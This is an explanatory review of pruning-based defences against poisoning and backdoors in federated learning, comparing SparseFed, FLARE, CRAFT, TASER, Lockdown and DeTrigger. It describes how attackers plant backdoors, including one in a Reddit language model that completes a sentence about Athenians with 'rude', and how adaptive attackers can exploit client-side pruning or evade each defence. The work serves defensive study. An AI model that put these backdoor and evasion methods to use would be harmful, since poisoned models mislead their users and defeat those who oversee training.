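For the Reddit test, Panda and colleagues instead copied the model replacement set-up of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, in which an attacker takes part briefly near the end of training. The backdoor made a language model complete a sentence about people in Athens with the word "rude". Few honest clients write such sentences, so honest training does little to counteract the backdoor. The server clipped updates at 3, either as the only defence or as part of SparseFed.

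The backdoor entered the model slightly faster with SparseFed than with clipping alone, but it also faded considerably faster after the attack. Panda and colleagues suggest that the backdoor entered faster because of k, which they had carried over from the image experiments without tuning. Another possible cause is the timing of the attack, since a fixed clipping bound gives less protection late in training.

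This is a weaker result than those on images, because SparseFed didn't keep the backdoor out. If the server released the model soon after the attack, the model would still contain the backdoor. An attacker who returned every few rounds might also renew the backdoor before it faded. Panda and colleagues show the result only as a curve and leave to future work a detailed study of how long such backdoors last.

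### Publication and later tests

All of these figures come from the preprint. The AISTATS abstract by Panda and colleagues describes a large open-source evaluation but gives no accuracy figures. Later researchers have tested SparseFed with other attacks and models, so their results don't replicate these tables. Both *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) and *FTA* (2023) report backdoors that SparseFed failed to stop.

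## When clients prune their own updates

SparseFed prunes on the server, but in many bandwidth-saving schemes each client prunes its own update before sending it. A malicious client can then choose which entries to send, and those entries no longer have to outrank the honest clients' entries to reach the model.

### What client-side pruning saves

A full update for ResNet9, which has 6.57 million parameters, is about 26 megabytes at four bytes per parameter. A client that keeps only the largest 1% of entries sends 65,700 values and their positions, or about half a megabyte. On a phone that uploads 1 megabyte per second, this cuts the upload from 26 seconds to half a second. When the server does the pruning, clients save upload time only if they also compress their updates, as in the FetchSGD version that Panda and colleagues tested.

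A malicious client can choose in advance the k entries its backdoor will use and train only those. Pruning then removes nothing from its update, even if the client follows the rule about how many entries to send.

### Averaging updates with missing entries

When only some clients send a given entry, the server can average it by dividing the sum by either the number of clients in the round or the number that sent the entry.

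The choice matters a great deal in the earlier example, where nine honest clients computed (0.6, −0.4, 0.1, 0) and clipping reduced the attacker's update to (0, 0, 0, 1). If each client keeps only its two entries largest in magnitude, the honest clients send (0.6, −0.4, 0, 0), and pruning leaves the attacker's update unchanged.

| Method | Change to the model |
|---|---|
| Server keeps the two largest entries of the average | (0.54, −0.36, 0, 0) |
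| Clients prune, server divides by ten | (0.54, −0.36, 0, 0.1) |
| Clients prune, server divides by the number of senders | (0.6, −0.4, 0, 1) |

Dividing by ten lets the attacker move the fourth parameter by 0.1, the same as with clipping alone. Dividing by the number of senders lets the attacker move it by 1, or by 6 without clipping, because no honest client sent that entry.

Client-side pruning can also remove honest clients' corrections. If each honest client's data push the fourth parameter back by 0.02, full updates would reduce the attacker's 0.1 to 0.082. With client-side pruning, each honest client cuts its small correction, so the attacker's entry keeps its full effect until error feedback makes the corrections large enough to send. This could matter in cases like the 2019 digit experiment, where honest clients' correctly labelled images counteracted the backdoor.

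### Does pruning make training easier to poison?

Jin argues that sparsified training is more exposed to poisoning than ordinary training because attackers can concentrate on a few parameters. In the scheme behind this claim, each client divides its model's parameters into small groups called packs. It sends the packs with the largest values and an index mask, a list of ones and zeros showing which packs it sent. The server averages each pack over the clients that sent it.

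Let f be the share of a pack's senders that are malicious, and let ε be the most by which a malicious client's version of a pack can differ from the honest average. Jin derives the bound

squared distance between the poisoned and clean models ≤ ε² × (sum of f² over all packs)

The preprint defines ε as a limit on the average difference, but the proof needs it to hold for every malicious client.

When clients send full updates, f is the same for every pack. If two of 20 clients are malicious, f is 0.1, and each pack adds 0.01ε² to the bound. With pruning, if both attackers send a pack but only one honest client does, f for that pack is 2/3, and the pack adds 0.44ε², or 44 times as much.

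Attackers can't gain this much influence over every pack. If all 18 honest clients also send the pack, f stays at 0.1. The attack therefore needs packs that honest clients rarely send, and changing these may do little damage to the main task. They may be more useful for a backdoor, since SparseFed is based on the assumption that backdoors use parameters honest clients rarely change.

The bound also doesn't show that pruning increases the total damage. In this example, the sum of f² across 1,000 packs is 10 when clients send full updates. Attackers who send only ten packs and control them almost completely reach about the same sum. Pruning lets them concentrate their influence, but the model as a whole may move no further.

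Part of the exposure arises because clients in this scheme send the parameters themselves, not the changes to them. If five of 20 clients each sent the value 2.0 for a parameter and the server divided the sum by 20, the parameter would fall to 0.5, so the server has to divide by the number of senders. If clients sent changes instead, the server could divide by 20 and remove the extra influence, but parameters that few clients send would change more slowly.

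### Checking the masks and signs

Jin proposes a defence, called FLARE in the 2025 version of the preprint and SafeSparse in the February 2026 version. It looks for suspicious clients in two ways before the server averages their updates.

The server first compares the index masks. For each pair of clients, it divides the number of packs both sent by the number at least one of them sent, a measure called Jaccard similarity. If two clients each send four packs and have three in common, their similarity is 3/5. A client's score is its average similarity to all the others. The server excludes clients whose score is below

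0.6 × (highest score + lowest score) / 2

The 0.6 is the default setting. Jin found that values of 0.8 or more excluded too many honest clients.

This threshold is lenient. Under the formula, the lowest-scoring client fails only if its score is below about 43% of the highest. When clients send half of their packs, a client that picks its half at random has an average similarity of about 1/3 to the others, so it passes unless the highest score is above roughly 0.78. An attacker could also copy a typical mask, replace only 5% of the packs, and still have a similarity of 0.90 to a client with the original mask. The mask check therefore gives little protection against attackers who concentrate on a few packs, which is the danger Jin's analysis identifies.

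Jin observed that honest clients' masks overlapped considerably even when their data differed. This is partly expected, because clients select packs by parameter size and all start the round from much the same model. Masks based on the largest changes might overlap less, which would make the check harder to set.

In the second check, the server looks at whether each client increased or decreased each parameter. To compare two clients, it uses only the packs that both sent, subtracts disagreements from agreements, and divides by the number of parameters compared. If they agree on 80 of 100 parameters, the result is 0.6. A clustering algorithm then looks for groups of clients that agree unusually often, and the server excludes every client in such a group.

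Many defences treat the largest group of similar updates as honest, but FLARE treats tight groups as malicious because, in Jin's measurements, attackers agreed with each other much more than honest clients did. This should work well against malicious clients that all send the same update, as in SparseFed's main experiments. But with the default settings and 20 clients, a group needs at least four members, so three attackers can't form one by themselves. A larger number of attackers could make their signs less alike. Honest clients with similar data could also form a group and lose their influence.

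### The attacks on FLARE

Jin trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. All 20 clients took part in every round, and eight were malicious from the tenth round on. Each client sent about half of its parameters, so the scheme saved far less bandwidth than one in which each client sends 1%.

None of the four attacks planted a backdoor:

- **Label flipping:** malicious clients reversed the order of all the class labels, so that in a ten-class task class 0 became class 9.
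- **Gaussian noise:** they sent random parameters with the same mean and variance as their trained model.
- **Inner product manipulation:** they sent updates that pushed the model in the opposite direction from honest training.
- **Scaling:** they multiplied their updates by a large factor.

The scaling attack comes from Bagdasaryan and colleagues' work on backdoors, but Jin used it only to disrupt training and measured only main-task accuracy.

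Plain averaging collapsed under inner product manipulation and scaling. Multi-Krum, which averages several updates that lie close to their neighbours, withstood scaling on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 but failed against noise and inner product manipulation on CIFAR-100. FLARE kept accuracy high and stable in these tests. According to the abstract of the revised version, the defence recovers up to 25.7% global accuracy. This figure appears only in the abstract, so it is unclear which dataset, attack and baseline it refers to, or whether it means percentage points.

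Jin concludes that defences designed for full updates fail when clients prune, but the experiments don't separate the effect of pruning from the effect of having so many attackers. The trimmed mean, for example, dropped the highest and lowest 10% of values, which with 20 clients is at most four values per parameter. Eight clients were malicious, so this defence could easily have failed with full updates too. Jin only tested sending between 40% and 60% of parameters, so there is no comparison with unpruned training.

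The numbers of attackers tested also favoured FLARE. Jin tested malicious shares of 20%, 30% and 40%, or four, six and eight clients. Four clients were just enough to form a group in the sign check. Backdoor attackers often make up a smaller share, such as the 2% in SparseFed's main tests. Detection also became less stable when clients sent a smaller share of their parameters, which is a concern because heavy pruning saves the most bandwidth.

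### Compression as a warning signal

A server could also look for attackers by measuring how much an update changes when it compresses it. Shome and Eiers (2026), in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, compute five statistics for each update and its compressed version:

- the length of the difference between them, relative to the original length
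- their cosine similarity, which measures how closely their directions agree
- the mean squared difference per entry
- the increase in the share of entries close to zero
- the ratio of the original file size to the compressed size

Under top-k pruning, most of these measure the same thing. Take the vector (3, −4, 0, 12) from the first section. Its squared entries add up to 169. Top-2 pruning keeps −4 and 12, which account for 160, and discards 3, which accounts for 9. The squared relative difference is 9/169, or 0.053, and the squared cosine similarity is 160/169, or 0.947. The two always add up to one:

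discarded share + retained share = 1

The mean squared difference is 9/4, which is the discarded share multiplied by the vector's squared length and divided by its four entries, so it adds information only about length. The last two statistics depend mostly on k, which is the same for every client. A server that monitors all five statistics therefore gets little more than one measure of how concentrated the update is. An attacker who matched the honest clients' retained share and length would look normal on nearly all five.

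The server also needs to see the entries that pruning discards. If a client has already kept only its k largest entries, applying the same top-k rule again changes nothing, so honest and malicious clients both show a discarded share of zero. The server would have to use a smaller k or rescale the updates first.

Shome and Eiers prefer error-bounded compression, which limits how far each restored value may be from the original. They chose SZ2, which predicts each value from others and stores the rounded prediction error. The result depends on how predictable the values are as well as on their size, so the five statistics can vary more independently.

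The experiment compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with nine malicious clients out of 25. The attackers used ALIE, which keeps malicious updates within the normal range of honest ones. Top-k kept 1% of the entries, and SZ2 had a relative tolerance of 0.01. The table shows the gap between malicious and honest clients in units of the typical spread among clients. It omits the signs because only the size of the gap matters here.

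| Statistic | Top-k | SZ2 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative difference | 3.32 | 9.64 |
| Mean squared difference | 3.73 | 4.38 |
| Share of entries near zero | not given in figures | 21.54 |
| Cosine similarity | not given in figures | 7.17 |
| Compression ratio | almost no information | 4.71 |

SZ2 exposed this attack more clearly than top-k, but the comparison covers only one dataset, one attack and one value of k. A different k might have produced larger gaps. Shome and Eiers also report accuracy only for SZ2, so the comparison doesn't show how top-k affects accuracy.

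### From compression statistics to a defence

Shome and Eiers built a defence called CRAFT on SZ2. The server decompresses each update, rescales it, compresses it again and computes the five statistics. It then finds the client whose nearest neighbours form the tightest majority, and gives other clients less weight the further their statistics are from that client's. A client at the edge of the majority gets about 6% of the weight it would have at the centre. The server then takes a weighted median for each parameter.

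The next table gives each method's lowest main-task accuracy across six attacks, again with nine of 25 clients malicious. Purchase is a dataset of shopping records. DnC removes clients whose updates stand out in suspicious directions, and it requires a rough estimate of how many clients are malicious.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
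| Median | 10.0% | 47.5% | 2.5% |
| Krum | 10.0% | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| DnC | 51.3% | 80.3% | 81.8% |
| CRAFT | 54.1% | 82.9% | 81.1% |

CRAFT had the highest accuracy in seven of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset and was within 1.7 points of the best method in the rest. DnC was about as good and beat CRAFT against all six attacks on Purchase. CRAFT's main advantage over DnC is that the server doesn't need to estimate the number of attackers.

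These results are about untargeted damage, and Shome and Eiers explicitly exclude backdoors. They argue that an attack too weak to change the compression statistics is also less likely to affect the model much. This reasoning doesn't transfer easily to backdoors, which can be effective without changing the model much, as the earlier example of a single pixel weight showed. A client that trains on mostly ordinary images and a few poisoned ones might send an update that compresses like the other clients' updates.

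The method also depends on honest clients having similar data. In a CIFAR-10 test with the Min-Max attack, which keeps malicious updates close to honest ones, the separation between attackers and honest clients fell from about 7.0 to 4.0 as the clients' data became less similar. The attackers still received only 1.2% of the total weight, compared with 36% under plain averaging. But SparseFed's main tests used even less similar data, with only one class of images per client.

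### Pruning frequencies instead of parameters

In *TASER*, Huang and Yang (2026) tested pruning against actual backdoors. They designed their defence for swarms of drones that train a model together without a server. Each drone, or node, exchanges updates only with its neighbours and prunes both the updates it sends and those it receives.

TASER prunes a gradient's frequencies instead of its individual entries. It uses the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, each with a coefficient giving its strength. For two numbers, the coefficients are their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, so the gradient (3, 1) becomes (2.83, 1.41). Keeping only the larger coefficient and reversing the transform gives (2, 2), whereas top-1 pruning of the original gradient gives (3, 0). Pruning frequencies can therefore change every parameter, while ordinary top-k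 pruning leaves most of them unchanged.

In each round, a node computes gradients on several batches of its own data and scores every frequency. It requests the coefficients of the k highest-scoring frequencies from its neighbours, combines the coefficients it receives, and converts the result back into an update.

Under this arrangement, a malicious neighbour can't choose which frequencies an honest node will use. If all neighbours answer every request, it also can't become the only contributor to a frequency. But it can still send any values for the requested frequencies, and the procedure doesn't limit their size.

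Huang and Yang expect the selection to remove backdoors because attackers who hide by imitating honest gradients concentrate their changes in a band of middle frequencies. They found this pattern when they compared 50 honest and 50 malicious clients over 400 rounds. Cruder attacks spread their changes more widely. Their explanation is that a careful attacker copies the honest low frequencies and avoids high frequencies that might look suspicious, leaving only the middle frequencies to change.

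However, what counts as a low or high frequency depends on the order in which the software lists the parameters. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer can change the frequencies without changing the network's predictions. The pattern may therefore not appear in every network.

### What the score adds to magnitude

For each frequency, a node adds up the squared coefficients from its batches to get the energy E. It also adds up the coefficients themselves and takes the absolute value to get D. The score is

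αE + (1 − α)D

where α is between 0 and 1. Huang and Yang intend E to show how much a frequency matters to the main task and D to show whether the batches agree on its direction.

Ordinary top-k applied to the average gradient would rank frequencies by D, because coefficients with opposite signs already cancel in the average. The score adds E, which can favour a frequency on which the batches disagree. The table shows two frequencies with α = 0.5.

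| Coefficients in four batches | E | D | Score | Score with coefficients 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.0202 |
| 3, −3, 3, −3 | 36 | 0 | 18 | 0.0018 |

The second frequency gets the higher score even though its coefficients cancel completely. If all coefficients are 100 times smaller, the first frequency scores higher, because E shrinks with the square of the coefficients and D doesn't. The same α can therefore give more weight to energy early in training and to agreement later, when gradients are smaller. Huang and Yang don't state which α they used.

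Each honest node computes the score on its own clean data, so an attacker can't raise a frequency's score simply by sending a large coefficient. This is probably the more useful difference from plain magnitude.

The rule for k is unclear too. Huang and Yang set k to the smaller of a bandwidth limit and a security threshold. They call the threshold a lower bound on k, but taking the smaller number makes it an upper bound. An upper bound makes more sense, because a smaller k removes more of the frequencies a backdoor might use.

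### TASER's results against backdoors

The tests used CIFAR-10 and a version of EMNIST with 62 classes of letters and digits. Of the 200 clients, 40 were malicious and poisoned 30% of their data. Ten randomly chosen clients took part in each of the 100 rounds, so each round had two attackers on average.

One attack relies on rare inputs that few honest clients hold, as in *Attack of the Tails*. The other, PFedBA, adjusts the trigger so that the backdoor's gradient resembles the main task's. TASER kept backdoor accuracy below 20% on both datasets. It lowered main-task accuracy by about 5% on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on EMNIST.

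A backdoor accuracy just under 20% would mean the attack still partly works, since a trigger with no effect would score at most about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on EMNIST if the classes are balanced. Huang and Yang plot most of their results as curves, so it is hard to tell how close TASER came to these levels.

They also varied k on CIFAR-10 with PFedBA:

| Frequencies kept | Backdoor accuracy | Main-task accuracy |
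|---|---|---|
| 30% | moderate | no figure given |
| 10% | about 15% | within 5% of the baseline |
| 5% | lower | severe loss |

Backdoor accuracy fell faster than main-task accuracy as k decreased, as it should under a useful pruning defence. But the workable range was narrow. Huang and Yang recommend keeping 10% to 20% of the frequencies, and 10% if many clients may be malicious.

TASER outperformed the other defences in these tests. Weak differential privacy gave almost no protection. FreqFed, which groups clients by the low frequencies of their updates, did better than most, but its backdoor accuracy rose sharply whenever it accepted a group containing many attackers. TASER avoided these sudden failures because it doesn't depend on identifying honest clients.

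Huang and Yang found that this form of pruning weakened two backdoor attacks, with moderate drawbacks. They didn't compare it with SparseFed or ordinary top-k, and the benefit could come from the frequencies, the score or simply discarding 90% of the update. They also didn't test an attacker who trains a backdoor to use the frequencies that honest nodes usually request.

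## Pruning neurons and weights instead of gradients

SparseFed and TASER prune updates, so they control how the model changes but leave every parameter in place. Model pruning deletes parts of the network, either single weights or whole neurons. Suppose a weight is 2.0 and its averaged update is +0.3. Gradient pruning can set the update to zero, which leaves the weight at 2.0, while model pruning sets the weight itself to zero.

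The two methods fail in different ways, so evidence that one works is not evidence that the other does. Gradient pruning doesn't remove a backdoor that is already in the model. Model pruning can remove one after training, but only if the backdoor depends on neurons or weights that the main task doesn't need.

### Finding inactive neurons without seeing the data

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, start from a finished model that may contain a backdoor. Earlier research on centrally trained models had found that triggers often activate neurons that stay nearly inactive on ordinary images. A defender with clean images can find these neurons and remove them. A federated server can't see the training data, so Wu and colleagues have the clients do the measuring:

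1. Each client runs its own examples through the finished model and records the average activity of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. A neuron here is a filter that scans the image for one pattern.
2. Each client ranks the neurons by activity, or votes on which ones to keep. The server combines the rankings or votes.
3. The server removes neurons one after another, starting with the least active, until accuracy on a small validation set drops too far.
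4. The clients may then train the pruned model for about ten more rounds to recover lost accuracy, which is called fine-tuning.
5. The server sets the most extreme weights in the same layer to zero. These are the weights more than Δ standard deviations from the layer's mean, and the server lowers Δ until accuracy suffers.

Malicious clients also rank the neurons. With ten clients and 50 neurons, one attacker can shift a backdoor neuron's average rank by 49/10, or about five places, by moving it from the bottom of their own ranking to the top. In a vote, the same attacker controls only one of ten votes.

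The last step removes the largest weights, whereas magnitude pruning usually removes the smallest. Wu and colleagues reason that most neurons in a pruned network support the correct label, so a backdoor needs a few extreme weights to outweigh them.

### How much of the effect comes from pruning

For Fashion-MNIST, Wu and colleagues used ten clients, one of them malicious, and gave each client images from only three classes. The trigger was a single pixel. They trained nine models, each with a backdoor that made it misclassify the same class as a different one of the other nine. On CIFAR-10, four of the ten clients were malicious, and each trained on a different piece of the trigger. The table gives average backdoor accuracy, then main-task accuracy, both in per cent.

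| Steps applied | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7 / 88.1 | 87.6 / 72.4 |
| Pruning | 23.6 / 82.8 | 46.6 / 71.9 |
| Pruning, weight adjustment | 1.9 / 82.5 | 13.0 / 71.1 |
| Pruning, fine-tuning, weight adjustment | 6.4 / 86.4 | 32.7 / 71.5 |

The main claim for Fashion-MNIST is that average backdoor accuracy fell from 99.7% to 1.9%, while main-task accuracy fell by about 5.5 points. Pruning caused most of the drop in backdoor accuracy and nearly all of the drop in main-task accuracy. After pruning, backdoor accuracy averaged 23.6%, but it was below 12% for seven of the nine target classes and still 94% and 88% for the other two. Weight adjustment then reduced those two to 0.2% and 3.2% and lowered main-task accuracy by only 0.3 points on average.

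Pruning was less dependable on MNIST, where Wu and colleagues tested 18 combinations of true and target digits. It brought backdoor accuracy below 10% in five cases when clients ranked the neurons and in seven when they voted. In all the others, backdoor accuracy stayed above 97%.

The server has no images with the trigger, so it can only use main-task accuracy to decide when to stop pruning. When the attacker made the model classify 9s with the trigger as 2s, pruning removed the backdoor before main-task accuracy fell. When the target was 0 instead, accuracy fell first, so the server stopped with the backdoor intact. Wu and colleagues conclude that some neurons serve both the backdoor and the main task.

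They attribute the varying success mainly to the attacker's choice of labels, but their own tests suggest that the trigger or chance also matters. In the main runs, pruning removed a backdoor from 9 to 1. When they varied the trigger's size for the same pair of digits, four of five backdoors survived pruning with an accuracy of at least 96.9%.

### Adjusting weights without pruning

*Toward Cleansing Backdoored Neural Networks in Federated Learning*, the conference version of Wu, Yang and colleagues' paper, also reports the effect of weight adjustment alone. In a small MNIST network, with 16 neurons in its last convolutional layer, it reduced average backdoor accuracy from over 99% to 3.2% and left main-task accuracy at 98.2%. In a larger network, with 50 neurons in that layer, average backdoor accuracy was 42.5%, and individual results ranged from 0.3% to 99.2%. The preprint had said that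 backdoor accuracy doesn't fall at all in the larger network.

These results allow a rough comparison of the steps on MNIST. The figures for pruning alone are averages of the 18 published results.

| Steps applied on MNIST | Backdoor accuracy | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 98.3% |
| Pruning by ranking | 72% | 95.8% |
| Pruning by vote | 61% | 95.8% |
| Weight adjustment | 42.5% | 97.5% |
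| Pruning, weight adjustment | 8.4% | 94.4% |
| Pruning, fine-tuning, weight adjustment | 4.7% | 96.9% |

Weight adjustment alone beat pruning alone on both measures, although neither was adequate. The rows come from separate training runs, so small differences mean little, but the combination did far better than either step by itself. This fits Wu and colleagues' explanation that a backdoor in a large network can spread over many spare neurons without any extreme weights. Once pruning has removed those neurons, the backdoor depends on fewer connections with larger weights, which the server can find.

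### Fine-tuning can restore the backdoor

On MNIST, fine-tuning raised main-task accuracy and lowered backdoor accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it raised main-task accuracy by only 0.4 points and increased backdoor accuracy from 13.0% to 32.7%. The harm was greatest for the four target classes where pruning had worked. Pruning alone had cut their backdoor accuracy to 12% or less, but it rose to between 45% and 50% after fine-tuning and weight adjustment. For the other five classes, backdoor accuracy was below 40% after the full procedure.

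The attackers take part in fine-tuning, so they probably rebuilt the backdoor in neurons that had survived pruning, this time without extreme weights. A server can't measure backdoor accuracy, so its operator would see only the small gain on the main task. The operator could avoid the problem by skipping fine-tuning, or by fine-tuning only on trusted data if any exist.

It is also unclear which network produced the CIFAR-10 figures. The preprint describes a network with four convolutional layers and the conference version names VGG11, which has eight, but both versions report the same results.

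Wu and colleagues also varied the number of attackers among ten MNIST clients. With more attackers, the backdoor neurons were ranked so that they escaped pruning, and pruning stopped working. The complete procedure still removed most of the backdoor when more than half of the clients were malicious, because weight adjustment uses no information from clients. The paper shows these results only as curves. It also describes attackers who falsify their rankings, train the backdoor into essential neurons or avoid extreme weights. It reports, without numbers, that the defence still worked against them when 10% of clients were malicious.

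### Why a federated backdoor is hard to cut out

*Lockdown* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023) gives another reason to doubt pruning after training. It tests an existing data-free method, which removes filters that react unusually strongly to small changes in their input, on two backdoored networks, one trained centrally and one by federated averaging. The backdoor filters stood out in the centrally trained network, but all filters in the federated one were similarly sensitive. Pruning the federated network enough to reduce backdoor accuracy to about 30% also lowered main-task accuracy by about 35 percentage points.

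Huang and colleagues call this poison coupling, meaning that the weights behind the backdoor look statistically similar to the other weights. One network of each kind is limited evidence for a general rule, but the result gave them a reason to intervene during training.

### How Lockdown separates the clients

In Lockdown, each client trains only a quarter of the parameters and records its choice in a mask. All clients start with the same random mask and revise it in every round:

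1. The client computes gradients on its own data and adds the parameters outside its mask with the largest gradients.
2. It trains the parameters in its mask and leaves the rest unchanged.
3. It drops the parameters in its mask with the smallest weights, as many as it added in step 1.
4. It sends its trained parameters and new mask to the server, which averages the changes.

The server divides each sum by the total number of clients, not the number of senders, so attackers gain no extra influence. After the last round, the server counts how many masks contain each parameter. With 40 clients, it zeroes every parameter that appears in fewer than 20 masks. This removes any parameter that only four attackers found useful.

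This last step accounted for much of the defence's effect. In tests with different amounts of poisoned data, it lowered backdoor accuracy by up to 80 points and raised main-task accuracy by up to 60. Huang and colleagues also examined one trained model and found a filter that was prominent in an attacker's mask but not in an honest client's. This filter fed most strongly into the output for "horse", the label the attackers wanted.

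In ResNet9 with the default settings, at least 96% of each client's final mask comes from the common starting mask, so the masks differ little. A client exchanges at most 0.01% of the network's parameters per round, and this share falls to zero over 200 rounds. That is about 660 parameters at first and no more than about 66,000 in total, or 4% of a mask. The attackers' backdoor must depend heavily on the few parameters they exchanged, or the final step could not remove it.

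### Lockdown against other defences

The main experiment used CIFAR-10 and 40 clients, four of which were malicious and added a plus-shaped trigger to half of their images. The backdoor figures here are what Huang and colleagues call the attack success ratio. They use "backdoor accuracy" for the share of triggered images that the model still labels correctly.

| Method | Main-task, similar data | Backdoor, similar data | Main-task, dissimilar data | Backdoor, dissimilar data |
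|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.0% | 66.1% | 88.8% | 86.4% |
| RLR | 86.3% | 4.3% | 72.9% | 29.5% |
| Krum | 76.4% | 4.3% | 43.4% | 11.1% |
| RFA | 90.8% | 83.7% | 88.3% | 90.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 90.9% | 61.7% | 88.3% | 84.6% |
| Lockdown | 90.1% | 7.1% | 86.1% | 3.4% |

RLR reverses the update to any parameter when too few clients agree on its direction. RFA replaces the average with the point that has the smallest total distance to all updates. When clients held similar data, RLR and Krum suppressed the backdoor slightly better than Lockdown but lost much more main-task accuracy. When clients' data differed, Lockdown had the lowest backdoor accuracy and lost only 2.7 points on the main task. It also cut communication by three quarters.

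The comparison doesn't include SparseFed or clipping on its own, so it doesn't show whether pruning the model works better than pruning updates. Huang and colleagues also tested Lockdown with clipping against attackers who enlarged their updates fivefold. Backdoor accuracy was 3.2%, but they don't report the result without clipping. They also print identical figures for similar and dissimilar data, which suggests a copying error.

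Results on other datasets were mostly similar. On CIFAR-100 with dissimilar data, Lockdown reduced backdoor accuracy from 74.8% to 2.5% and main-task accuracy from 67.7% to 63.8%. On Fashion-MNIST it left backdoor accuracy at 15.6%. On TinyImageNet backdoor accuracy fell to about 3%, but even the undefended model classified only about 12% of ordinary images correctly, so that result is weak evidence that Lockdown works.

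Attackers who poisoned less of their data did slightly better against the defence. When clients held dissimilar CIFAR-10 data, backdoor accuracy was 3.3% if attackers poisoned 80% of their images and 7.6% if they poisoned 5%. Huang and colleagues explain that a lightly poisoned client chooses nearly the same parameters as an honest one. The defence also weakened as the number of attackers grew. When they made up 40% of the clients, it reduced backdoor accuracy by about 30 points in the worst case.

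### Lockdown's adaptive tests

Huang and colleagues designed two attacks against their own defence. In FixMask, attackers keep their starting mask throughout training. In Omniscience, attackers know which parameters will survive the final removal and train only those. The table gives backdoor accuracy, then main-task accuracy, in per cent.

| Attack and settings | Similar data | Dissimilar data |
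|---|---|---|
| FixMask, default settings | 63.5 / 89.9 | 86.3 / 86.8 |
| FixMask, more parameters exchanged | 3.5 / 88.5 | 4.6 / 85.7 |
| FixMask, more exchanged and different starting masks | 5.8 / 88.5 | 3.7 / 86.9 |
| Omniscience | 44.7 / 89.3 | 86.3 / 86.8 |

With default settings, the FixMask attack made the backdoor almost as effective as it was with no defence. Raising the initial exchange from 0.01% to 10% of the parameters stopped the attack but lowered main-task accuracy by about one point. Lockdown had no defence against the Omniscience attack, though Huang and colleagues consider this attack hard to carry out because attackers would need the other clients' masks or the server's final mask. The results for the two attacks are identical when clients have dissimilar data, so one of them may also be a copying error.

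### DeTrigger: estimating the trigger first

Wu and colleagues' method and Lockdown identify suspicious parts of a network without knowing the trigger. *DeTrigger* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2024) tries to reconstruct the trigger. The server needs a few clean images and access to each client's model. It computes how the model's output would change if each pixel changed, and averages the result over the images. In a backdoored model, the pixels that form the trigger tend to stand out. The server adds the estimated trigger to clean images, and if the model's answers switch to one label, it zeroes the weights that respond most strongly to the trigger. It then averages the cleaned model with the others.

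Discarding the malicious models would be simpler, but it can lose useful knowledge. In a small MNIST test, only the attackers held images of the digits 7 to 9. Excluding their models reduced backdoor accuracy from 50% to 2%, but accuracy on those three digits fell from 90% to 38%.

The main tests had 100 clients, 25 of them malicious, with a coloured square as the trigger. Lee and colleagues report how much pruning reduced each accuracy:

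| Dataset and network | Drop in backdoor accuracy | Drop in main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 87.7% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100, small network | 98.9% | 5.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 86.8% | 3.9% |
| STL-10, ResNet18 | 97.6% | 2.1% |

The DeTrigger paper describes the effect on the main task as minimal, which is hard to reconcile with the 10.1% drop. As with Lockdown and the neuron-pruning method, the figures come from the team that designed the defence, so other researchers need to confirm them with newer attacks. The tests also cover only triggers that occupy fixed pixels. A semantic backdoor, such as one that responds to green cars, has no fixed patch for the server to reconstruct. Because the server has to inspect each client's model, DeTrigger can't work with secure aggregation, whereas the method of Wu and colleagues needs only the finished model and the combined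 rankings or votes.

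## Attackers who adapt, and what independent benchmarks show

A pruning rule such as top-k is fixed and usually published, so an attacker can learn it and plan for it. If a test uses an attacker who doesn't know the rule, backdoor accuracy may be low only because of that ignorance. With dissimilar data, for example, Lockdown's backdoor accuracy rose from 3.4% to 86.3% once the attackers planned for the defence. Most other pruning studies tested only attackers who had prepared for clipping or for no defence.

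### SparseFed against an attacker who knows the top k

Panda and colleagues accept that a defence needs this kind of test. They reason that an attacker would have to know which k entries the server is about to apply to exploit SparseFed. They consider this unrealistic, but they gave their attacker the list anyway and confined its changes to those entries. It did only negligibly better than the ordinary attack.

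Main-task accuracy was 76.57% in one of the two runs and 77.02% in the other. The first figure is 6.61 points below the 83.18% that SparseFed reached with k = 5,000 and no attackers. Panda and colleagues list the same 6.61-point loss under attack for the CIFAR-10 test where attack accuracy was 25.6%, so the adaptive attacker was probably compared with that result and not with the 4.6% in the main table. If so, a negligible gain means that the model still learned about a quarter of the attacker's 500 wrong labels. The attack would also have lowered main-task accuracy by 6.6 points, on top of the loss from the defence itself.

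The test gave the attacker better information than a real one would have, although real clients can see the server's past choices because it broadcasts which parameters it has changed. The test also limited the attacker to entries that honest clients were already pushing hardest, and Panda and colleagues note that this works only if those entries are of some use to the attack. An unrestricted attacker with the same information might do better. The test also looked at one round at a time, while error feedback carries leftovers from one round to the next. It is therefore reasonable evidence that knowing the top k doesn't help much within a single round, but weak evidence about attackers who plan over many rounds.

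### Backdoors in rarely changed parameters

Two of SparseFed's researchers, Ashwinee Panda and Prateek Mittal, also worked on *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda et al., 2022), an attack that bears on SparseFed's main assumption. The paper reports that backdoors tend to last about twice as long after the attacker leaves if they are in parameters that honest training rarely changes.

As Zhang and colleagues note, SparseFed ought to do well against such a backdoor, because top-k pruning is meant to leave out exactly those parameters. When they tested it on Reddit comments with an LSTM, an older kind of language model, SparseFed weakened the attack but didn't stop it, and the backdoor still lasted longer than an ordinary one. They show the result only as curves. Error feedback may be a cause, since it can delay an attacker's entries instead of removing them, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

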